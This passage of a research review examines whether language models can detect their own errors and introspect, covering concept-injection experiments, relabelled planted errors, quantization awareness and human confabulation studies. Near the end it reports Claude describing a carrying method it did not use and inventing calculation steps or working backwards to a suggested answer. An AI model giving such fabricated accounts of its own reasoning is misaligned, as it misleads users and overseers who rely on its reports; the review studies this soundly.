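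Repeating the claim under an outside label made the models much more likely to call it wrong. In 10 of 12 model-task combinations, at least one label produced a significant increase, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination used only 30 problems, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain.

Qwen 2.5 72B judged every reply, including its own, and counted a success only if the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. A reply that ignored the claim, recalculated and gave the right final answer did not count. The results for two models on mathematics show that the difference is large.

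| Where the claim appeared | Qwen 2.5 72B named the error | Qwen's final answer was right | Llama 3.3 70B named the error | Llama's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning only | 17% | 77% | 0% | 70% |
| Also in a user's message | 43% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| Also in system "memory" | 70% | 80% | 87% | 57% |

The labels had no significant effect on whether the final answer was right. Llama never named the error when the error appeared only in its own reasoning, but it still answered 70% of the problems correctly. Relabelling could therefore help a user a lot in finding out which step was wrong, but would do little to help them get the right answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have not learned to treat it as something they can point to and reject.

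Repeating the claim also draws attention to it, which could explain the result even if the label had no effect. To test this, the researchers repeated the claim in the same position but inside Qwen's own reasoning. Qwen named the error in 23% of cases, compared with 70% when the repeated claim was in the memory block, so attention alone can't account for most of the difference.

It is less clear that the role label is responsible. Putting the repeated claim in plain brackets or a meaningless tag raised Qwen's rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" reached only 30%. So the system role did no better than brackets, and the word "memory" accounted for most of the difference. On these problems, the bare claim in a user's message did slightly better than the brackets, at 43%. The rate seems to depend on whether the text presents the claim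 as a separate item to comment on, and a role label is one way to do that.

Telling Qwen to distrust itself, by contrast, lowered its rate, to 3% when the prompt warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors and to zero when it warned that the arithmetic might be wrong. Asking it to point out any wrong value by name doubled the basic rate to 33%, and adding the memory block then raised it only 7 points more. Again, a specific request worked better than a general warning.

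The main experiments relabelled only wrong claims, so they don't establish that the labels made models better at telling wrong claims from correct ones. The effect was also smaller for models that already did well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified every error under every label, but Qwen3-30B, which also reasons before answering, gained 30 points from the memory block. Chen and colleagues, like Tsui, tested models from 2025 or earlier.

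### Telling one's own words from someone else's

If a model treats its own claims differently from a user's, it matters whether it can tell them apart. In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from something perceived or imagined. Psychologists have linked failures of it to confabulation, hallucinations and delusions. A patient who claims to have clapped may similarly be remembering an intended movement as a real one. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues (2010) examined this possible connection in *The Role of Reality Monitoring in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*.

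In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models from the Gemma and Llama families a memory test adapted from one used with people. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second, while in others it received only the first and had to come up with the second itself. The researchers then asked the model where the second word had come from.

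When the researchers asked within the same trial, the models identified their own words 100% of the time, partly because they tended to label words as their own. In one version of the test, Gemma 3 12B also mislabelled more than half of the researcher-supplied words as its own.

The pattern reversed when the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about them. On average, they correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied ones. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 38% and 76%. Most models then had a sensitivity (d′) close to zero, so the better score on supplied words came mainly from a tendency to answer that words had been supplied. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 sessions. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, with a d′ of about 2 in the shorter sessions.

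Like the models, people mistake imagined words for ones they saw more often than the reverse. But people usually score well above chance on similar tests, while most of these models did not. After the delay, the models' confidence was also unrelated to whether they had identified the source correctly.

The test may have been harder than an ordinary conversation for two reasons. The models had to repeat the words they were given, so those words also appeared in the models' own turns, and the role label alone did not show whether a model had been given a word or had generated it. The researchers also kept the software's default limit on text length, so the longer sessions may have lost some of their earliest messages.

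Feedback did not reliably fix the problem. Llama 3.3 70B became slightly better at identifying the source in the shorter sessions, but its confidence became a misleading indicator of whether it was right. Gemma 3 12B began attributing its own words to the user and the user's words to itself.

Ranjan and colleagues worry that a model that loses track of which words are its own will treat its mistakes as facts from the user. Chen's results suggest the opposite could also happen, since a model may question a claim more readily if it attributes the claim to the user. Much may depend on the rest of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues added a wrong claim to Qwen's memory block on problems it had previously solved, its final answer adopted the claim only 3% of the time. When they told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the figure rose to 70%.

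### Errors that the model really made

Planted errors are good for testing the effect of a label because the model can often produce the right answer. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to how much relabelling would help in practice. A model that can add 1 and 1 doesn't normally answer 3, so its own errors are more likely to involve facts it hasn't learned or problems it can't solve.

Tsui therefore also collected errors that small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. When he moved these errors into the user's turn, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Many of the problems were very hard, but excluding two sets of advanced problems raised the rates on the remaining mathematics only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

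Tsui treats these figures as a lower limit on how many of the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. But the figures don't show that changing the label caused the improvement. Moving the error also gives the model a new attempt at the problem, which may explain some of the successes. Larger models can do better on easier questions. Gemma 3 27B rejected about a third of its wrong trivia answers when asked directly whether they were correct.

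A model can therefore miss its own error for two reasons. It may be able to recognise the error but fail to because of where the error appears. Or the ignorance that produced the error may also prevent the model from recognising it. A model that wrongly believes a novel came out in 1925 will probably accept that date in anyone's work. This second reason is similar to Nozari's account of aphasia, in which the weak links that lead a patient to the wrong word also make the error harder to notice.

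Gemma was more likely to accept its own trivia errors than another model's plausible wrong answers, which points to the second reason. It judged both kinds of answer in a new prompt, so the difference probably doesn't come from a label marking some answers as its own.

The same distinction applies to self-preference, the tendency of models that judge several answers to favour their own. One possible cause is that the model can see which answer is its own. Another is that it judges answers by the same knowledge and tastes it used to write its own. Making the answers anonymous would remove only the first cause. *Verification Mirage* found that models accept their own errors more readily even when nothing identifies the source, which suggests that anonymity won't always be enough.

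However, Chen and colleagues cite research by Pan and others in which most assistant models trusted a user's statement over their own when the two disagreed. A model may thus be quicker to spot a planted error in a user's message than in its own, but still give way when the user confidently disagrees.

### Which remedies fit which cause

When the model could recognise the error but doesn't, changing how the answer is presented may be enough. A user can paste it into a new message as work to review and ask which step is wrong. Letting the model reason in writing also helps, and developers can train models on examples that contain corrections. However, starting a new chat removes any stored sign of the model's doubt about the answer.

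When a model makes an error out of ignorance, it needs information that it didn't use the first time. This could come from a reliable source, a test of the program it wrote, or a different model that doesn't have the same gap in its knowledge. Sometimes more computation, such as writing out a sum in full, is enough. Telling the model that someone else wrote the answer provides neither new information nor more computation.

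Tsui suggests that systems with several AI agents could reduce the blind spot, because each agent receives the others' work as outside text. If all the agents are copies of one model, this helps only with errors that the model can recognise. A copy with the same false belief will probably approve the mistake, and its approval may look like independent confirmation.

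## Can a model perceive its own internal states, or does it guess?

A user who doubts a model's answer may ask, "Did you know that, or were you guessing?" The user usually can't tell from the transcript, because a guess and a remembered fact can look the same. To reply truthfully, the model would need information about the computation that produced its original answer. But it could write a plausible reply without that information, because its training text includes many people's descriptions of their own thoughts.

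A self-report can be accurate without perception. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because it was trained to say so. To count as perception, a report has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report even if the visible text were the same. The report should also draw on privileged access, meaning access to information about the model's own state that an observer could not get from that text.

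Kumaran and colleagues' interventions showed that Gemma's confidence ratings depend on its internal state. But this doesn't establish privileged access, since another model might judge the same trivia answer just as well from its own knowledge. For the same reason, a model can find an error without privileged access, though it needs that access to tell a user whether it was guessing.

### Do models know themselves better than other models do?

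One way to test whether a model has privileged access to its own states is to compare its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and others trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it had information its behaviour alone did not reveal.

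A model could predict its own answers without observing an internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it could do so by simulating itself, as Binder and colleagues acknowledged. It would work out what it would answer and then describe that answer, much as a person can predict their answer to a sum by doing the sum. Self-simulation would be little help in finding errors, because a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia could correctly predict that it will say "Sydney".

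Song and others found no comparable advantage in models' knowledge of language. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that similarity between models largely explained the cases where a model did seem to know itself best. Two models that have learned much the same things will predict each other well without introspection.

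These results are compatible because Binder's model was specifically trained to predict itself and Song's test concerned a different kind of knowledge. But neither experiment measured what was happening inside the model when it gave its report.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

It is hard to check a report about an internal state when nobody knows what the state is. Lindsey avoids this problem by creating the state, using a method called concept injection:

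1. Ask the model to "Tell me about dust" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. What remains is a pattern associated with dust.
2. In a new chat, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
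4. From just before that question until the end of the reply, add the dust pattern to the activations at the chosen layer, multiplied by a number that sets its strength. On control trials, add nothing.

Both kinds of trial have the same text up to the end of the question, so someone who reads only that text can do no better than guess.

Suppose a researcher injected "love" and asked the model what it was thinking about. The model would naturally begin "I am thinking about", and the injection would then push it towards the word "love". This report would be accurate and would depend on the injected state, but the model need not have recognised anything before it finished the sentence. The yes-or-no question avoids this problem because the concept of love doesn't make "yes" a more likely answer than "no". To answer "yes", the model has to work out from the injected pattern that something unusual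 is present.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The released versions of Claude that Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. When Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", the models did not start answering "yes".

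Most trials failed, some of them oddly. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. In another trial it began to deny the injection, used the word "amphitheaters", and then said it had detected a thought about amphitheaters. This detection doesn't count as perceiving an internal state, because anyone reading the reply could have noticed the stray word.

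Even the successful replies contain unverified details. Opus 4.1 described one injection as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be embellishments that the prompt encouraged. Performance also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies hinted at the right concept.

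Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary self-check. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's own turn and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, the model said the word was intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer depended on earlier activations and not just on whether the word fitted. The result also shows how a model can sincerely claim to have intended a word it didn't produce, much as some patients seem to mistake a planned movement for a real one.

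### Real detection, invented content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. They gave separate scores for detecting an injection and for naming the injected concept.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Concept named correctly, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
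| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The percentages cover only coherent replies, and Qwen's two best rates come from different layers, layer 30 for detection and layer 70 for naming. The control samples were small, so zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, which is still far below 54%.

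Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". If the model had partly read the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "thunder" for "lightning". These would not appear among the wrong guesses, because the grader counted even loosely related words as correct. But the 13.9% graded correct already includes them, so Qwen rarely came close to the right concept.

"Apple" seems to be a default. Without any injection, Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". Llama almost never answers that request with "apple", yet "apple" was its most common wrong guess too, and Lederman and Mahowald don't know why. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

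Three further experiments support the idea that detecting and naming are separate processes. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the usual "Ok" in the model's earlier turn with the concept word, such as "Bread". This improved naming much more than detection. At layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6% to 24%, while detection rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer.

In another experiment, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Many of its correct answers must therefore have come from the injection pushing it towards the word as it wrote, as in the "love" example. The third experiment measured how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

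The best explanation is that Qwen detects that something is unusual and then invents what it is. Its "yes" depends on its internal state, but its answer "apple" mostly doesn't. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people make up part of what they report about their own minds. If ordinary self-checks work the same way, a model that says "Yes, I made a mistake in the second step" could be right that it made a mistake but have invented the step, and the user couldn't tell this from the wording.

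A model may have information about an injection even when it answers "no". When the models denied an injection, their middle layers often favored "yes" much more than on control trials, but later layers reversed this.

### Would the model say yes to anything?

An injection might also make a model more willing to agree to strange claims. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this when they asked simple questions whose answer was obviously "no". One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which an injected Qwen said yes 23% of the time. Questions in the same format as the injection test were more of a problem. For example, the researchers told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands and would do so on half of the trials.

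With an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16% of coherent replies, but it always said no without an injection. Both rates were lower than the rate at which Qwen reported real injections in the same settings, so a tendency to say yes can't account for all of the detection, though it could account for a fair part of it.

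Qwen was also shown a transcript of another model taking the test and asked whether that model had received an injection. It had no evidence either way. Yet at many layers, when Qwen itself was under injection, it answered yes about the other model as often as about itself.

At some early layers, Qwen answered yes much more often about itself than about another model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but they later withdrew that interpretation. The question about the other model came in a much longer prompt, and when they rewrote that prompt to be about Qwen, Qwen answered yes less often about itself too. With a short prompt about another model, Qwen answered yes far more often, although often still less than it did about itself. The remaining difference may reflect real self-access, but they are now less confident about this.

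### Is it only a sense that something is odd?

Singh and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about two kinds of introspection study. In one kind, researchers measure something in a model's activations and label pieces of text by the result. They then show the model some labeled examples and ask it to label new ones. Labeling them correctly seems to require the model to read its own activations.

Singh and colleagues showed that two studies don't establish that models have privileged access to their internal states, because an observer could have done as well as the models. The first study used questions on which the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Labels graded how strongly each of the competing answers showed up inside the network on a three-level scale. Llama 3 70B predicted the grade correctly 46% of the time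 for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A simple classifier that received only stored representations of the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. It had no information about the rest of the prompt, including whether there was a conflict. In the second study, the models no longer succeeded when Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with ones that had no connection to the meaning of the text.

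Concept injection doesn't have this weakness, because the text doesn't reveal the injection. But in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials that had no injection but opened with a long list of lines such as "You are obsessed with [word]." On 48.5% of these trials, Gemma 3 27B said that a thought had been injected, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection and none of the trials with neither an injection nor the list.

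That comparison is a little unfair because Gemma could choose only between an injection and nothing. A prompt like this does create an unusual state, so "nothing" would have been a strange description of it. Singh and colleagues therefore gave models a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B still failed to distinguish reliably between an injection and a manipulated prompt.

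In one version of this test, Llama's answers carried some information. It chose "injection" on 40% of the trials with an injection, 17% of those with a manipulated prompt and 12% of those with neither. But it attributed 38% of the real injections to a manipulated prompt, although the prompts on those trials had not been manipulated. Anyone reading the text could have ruled that out, so on this point the model did worse than an outside observer, whereas privileged access should have helped it do better.

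Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be sensitive to irregularity in general. They also argue that even a perfect score would not prove introspection in a strong sense. A program could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations became too large, without representing its own state as a state. This objection matters for whether "introspection" is the right word, but less for whether a report carries information. Even a simple check like this one carries some information if it is triggered more often when something is wrong.

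### What happens inside the network

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B comes to report an injected concept. Different concepts activate different components in the layers just after the injection. These components then suppress a shared set of later ones that otherwise push the model towards answering "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits the results from Qwen and Llama.

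Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two concepts and then its reverse. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both versions triggered detection 23% of the time. This is evidence against the explanation that some injected patterns point in a direction that means "yes". If there were only one such direction, reversing a pattern that triggers a "yes" should never trigger another.

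The ability also depends on training. Before its assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies.

Macar and colleagues argue that models can perceive their own internal states better than they normally show. When they removed a direction in Gemma's activations linked to refusing requests, detection rose from 11% to 64%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. Most of that gain could come from a lower criterion for reporting a detection. The new rates give a d′ of about 1.8, but the original d′ would have been about the same if the true false-alarm rate had been 1 in 1,000.

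Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided the yes-or-no problem by asking where the change was. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or nowhere, and asked the model to pick the position or say "none". They used only the first token of the reply, so the model could not find clues in its own writing. Gemma 3 12B picked the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3-4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, compared with 10% for choosing a position at random. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers had kept the concepts that each model located best in earlier trials.

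Zou and colleagues also replaced the marked word in the visible text with the concept's name, without an injection, and the models rarely picked out that position. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald's stray "Bread" caused no false alarms on its own. Both results count against the idea that any oddity is enough to trigger a detection, but one misplaced word is a much milder oddity than a prompt that insists on an obsession.

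One small group of components mainly affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two components in a later layer affected which position it named. The researchers set the first group to the values it had during an injection at one position, and the later components to the values they had during an injection at a second position. The model then named the second position about 38% to 40% of the time and the first 3% to 5% of the time.

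A model can locate an injection without a broad view of its own workings. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on OLMo 3 32B with nine sentences and compared the model's answers with a probe's. The injections were four times as large as typical activations.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early (8.4 billion tokens) | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
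| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe found the altered sentence 37% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. An injection of this size evidently leaves an easy-to-read trace, so a model that learns to report it may have learned something quite narrow. The model's score also depended heavily on the set-up, falling to 37.7% when the researchers made the injection at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

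Other states are easy to find with a probe but almost never appear in a model's reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changes a model's behaviour and remains readable at the point where its answer forms. Only one way of asking about the state produced more reports than matched controls, by 2.2 percentage points. After training, however, the model could name the state without error.

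A problem with this kind of training is that a model can learn to report an internal state accurately by relying on something that accompanies the state instead of the state itself. *A Closer Look* credits this finding to Tang and others. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes in its title to alter internal states during training so that such shortcuts stop working.

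Few studies test for privileged access by comparing a model's reports about itself with an outside observer's judgments. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) identifies only one earlier study in which a truly independent observer judged the same visible output, and that study concerned a software setting rather than an internal state that researchers had altered.

### Asking a damaged model about its damage

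An injection lasts for one reply, whereas *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a lasting change to themselves, by analogy with the clinical condition. The change was quantization, which stores a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at lower precision to save memory. The researchers reduced each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4, and 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values.

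An earlier study had already given reason to expect poor results. Song and colleagues asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Izawa and colleagues report that the models judged their own temperature no better than another model's.

Izawa and colleagues asked four models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, whether the models had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights used. The researchers used 240 versions of the questions to keep the order of the options from affecting the results. The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit ones did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely between quantization methods. The researchers attribute the shifts to generally worse performance rather than awareness.

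Some patients regain awareness by watching themselves on video, so the researchers also showed the models their own writing. This made no consistent difference. To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell which of the three versions was running. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The text that the models wrote | just under 40% |
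| Activations while reading a prompt, early and middle layers | nearly 100% |
| The same, final third of the layers | above 80% |

The activations reveal the quantization almost perfectly, but the models' answers don't reflect this. Rereading the text could not have helped much, because it contains little evidence of the quantization.

The comparison with anosognosia is weaker than the title suggests. A patient who can't clap has an obvious deficit, whereas these models' writing had barely changed. The classifiers also had labeled examples from all three versions. A model has only its current activations and no full-precision ones to compare them with, so it might be unable to detect a change.

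The models identified text more accurately when they could compare samples. After training, the full-precision models picked out the 4-bit model's text from a set of three more than 85% of the time. When they saw only one text and had to say which version had written it, training raised their accuracy only from 33% to 38%.

Izawa and colleagues then tried to teach the models to read their own activations. They added a small set of extra weights, shared by the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions, and trained those weights on questions about precision. All three versions received identical text but had to give different answers, so training could succeed only by using internal differences between them. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even on questions with new wording.

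The models had learned something very narrow. When the researchers quantized them with a different method, the 8-bit versions all reported 16 bits. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers kept the method but changed how many weights shared a rounding scale. Training on two methods didn't fix this. After training, the models were more likely to say they were quantized or abnormal at 8 and 4 bits, but also at 16 bits, where nothing was wrong.

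The models had learned to label particular activation patterns correctly, but not to recognise quantization in general. Izawa and colleagues suggest that a model could instead memorise what its activations look like at full precision and report any departure from that baseline. They leave testing this to future work.

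## When a model explains why it erred, is the explanation true?

If a model is asked why it got an answer wrong and replies "I forgot to carry the 1", an answer key can't confirm that this was the cause. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, and they address it by setting up situations in which they know the cause but the person explaining may not.

### Explaining what the other hand did

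Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Researchers can then show a picture to one hemisphere without the other seeing it. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left can speak.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known experiment. Researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not seen the snow scene. In another experiment, researchers instructed a patient's right hemisphere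 to stand. The patient stood up and explained that he was thirsty and wanted a drink.

The speaking hemisphere had seen the claw and could see which cards the hands had chosen. An onlooker who knew only that much, and nothing of the snow scene, might well have guessed the same explanation. The explanation would presumably have been the same if the right hemisphere had chosen the shovel because it saw a garden, so it carried no information about the cause of the choice.

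These cases come from a few patients with very unusual brains, so they don't show how often anyone else does this. The theory built on them is also less well supported than the cases. Marinsek and colleagues, who include Michael Gazzaniga, the leading researcher on split brains, propose that the left hemisphere creates explanations and the right rejects those that don't fit. But they acknowledge that two brain-stimulation studies found the opposite of what they would predict. Disrupting a region on the right made people rely more on their prior beliefs when reasoning, and disrupting its counterpart on the left made them rely on those beliefs less. Split-brain patients also don't generally develop delusions, so the left hemisphere probably does some checking too.

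### Reasons that were not the causes

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people with intact brains often explain themselves in a similar way. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

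In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to prompt "Tide" when the researchers asked for a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of these answers from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

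People also credited things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the scene's emotional impact, but leaving it out had no detectable effect. Students who hadn't read it also predicted it would have increased the impact.

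That last result is the most important for Nisbett and Wilson's theory. They propose that people asked for a cause judge which causes would be plausible, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. An outsider can judge plausibility equally well. On this view, explanations are often true, because the real cause is often the obvious one.

An older experiment by Maier shows why even a correct explanation can be weak evidence of insight. Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging, and they typically soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third credited the swinging cord. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that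 the swinging cord had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A cue can influence a choice without being its main cause, so a student who said "My mother uses Tide" may have been partly right. The position effect appears only in a comparison of many shoppers, and some of those who took the pair on the right would have taken it anyway.

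*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't show that introspection about deciding is untrustworthy, because people could be aware of making a decision without being aware of what caused it. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who asks "why", because that person wants to know the cause.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence comes from groups, so it can't establish that any particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it.

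People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported in interviews afterwards. When they missed a switch, many gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made. Some of these reasons must have been invented, because they referred to features that only the rejected face had. Other people accidentally described the face they had chosen. The researchers call the failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

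Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for switched and real choices. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) then used word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning to compare 163 explanations of switched choices with 228 explanations of real ones, and found very few differences. These results show that the wording of a reason is a poor guide to whether it is true, but not that people also invent their reasons for real choices.

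A serious objection is that people may notice a switch and say nothing. According to The Psychologist, Johansson told The Digest, a psychology blog, that the interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that only about 10% of adolescents showed at the time that they had noticed, compared with 55% to 58% afterwards.

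*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with 41 people, who chose between photographs on a computer. The software switched eight of each person's choices. People reported 56% of the switches at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been involved, people identified more, bringing the total to 92%. Their pupils also widened after switches they hadn't mentioned, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised.

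Ten people explained their choices without ever mentioning that pictures had been switched. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. By their own account, they knew they hadn't chosen it, so they were doing something closer to playing along than confabulating. ChatGPT may have been doing the same when it apologised for the giraffe.

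Grassi and colleagues go too far in calling this conclusive evidence about choice blindness. Some participants may have worked out which pictures had been switched only when they saw the pairs again. The card trick was probably also more convincing than a wrong picture on a screen, which people can easily blame on a computer error or on pressing the wrong key. Participants reported switches at the time at more than four times the rate in the original study. Still, 30 of the 41 mentioned the switches before the researchers revealed them, so silence is clearly poor evidence that someone hasn't noticed.

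### When people do know how they chose

More recent evidence suggests that people can explain some of their choices quite well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. The options differed in nine features, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

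The correlation between each person's two sets of weights, where 1 would be perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes.

People could have inferred their weights from their remembered choices, as an outsider might. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The people who made the choices evidently had some information beyond the choices themselves, perhaps including memories of what they had been thinking.

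This is compatible with the stockings result. Morris's participants deliberately weighed features on a list, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that hardly anyone would suspect. A person may know that a large kitchen affected their choice without knowing that its position on the screen also did.

### How a model says it adds

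Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a standard explanation of a calculation it had done differently. The researchers followed the computation through the network and found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that its last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

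The human writing a model learns from contains many explanations of carrying and few, if any, of the model's own two paths. So its reply, like the shopper's remark about the stockings, gives a standard reason for that kind of result. Nobody calls people confabulators because they can't describe what their neurons do, but the model did more than leave out low-level detail. It described a carrying step, and the researchers found a different process.

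The difference would matter if the model made a mistake, such as answering 85. The explanation "I forgot to carry the 1" would be convincing, because leaving out the carried 1 does give 85. But if the model had used its two paths, it would not have been carrying digits at all, and the more likely error would be a rough estimate that was too low, combined with a correct last digit.

Written working can also misdescribe the computation. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to that answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, they did find the intermediate step that Claude had written down. The same model can therefore give true and false accounts of its calculations in much the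 same style.

These findings come from a few traced examples in an older model, and the tracing method captures only part of what a network does. They are good evidence that such mismatches occur, but they don't show how often.

### Hints that go unmentioned

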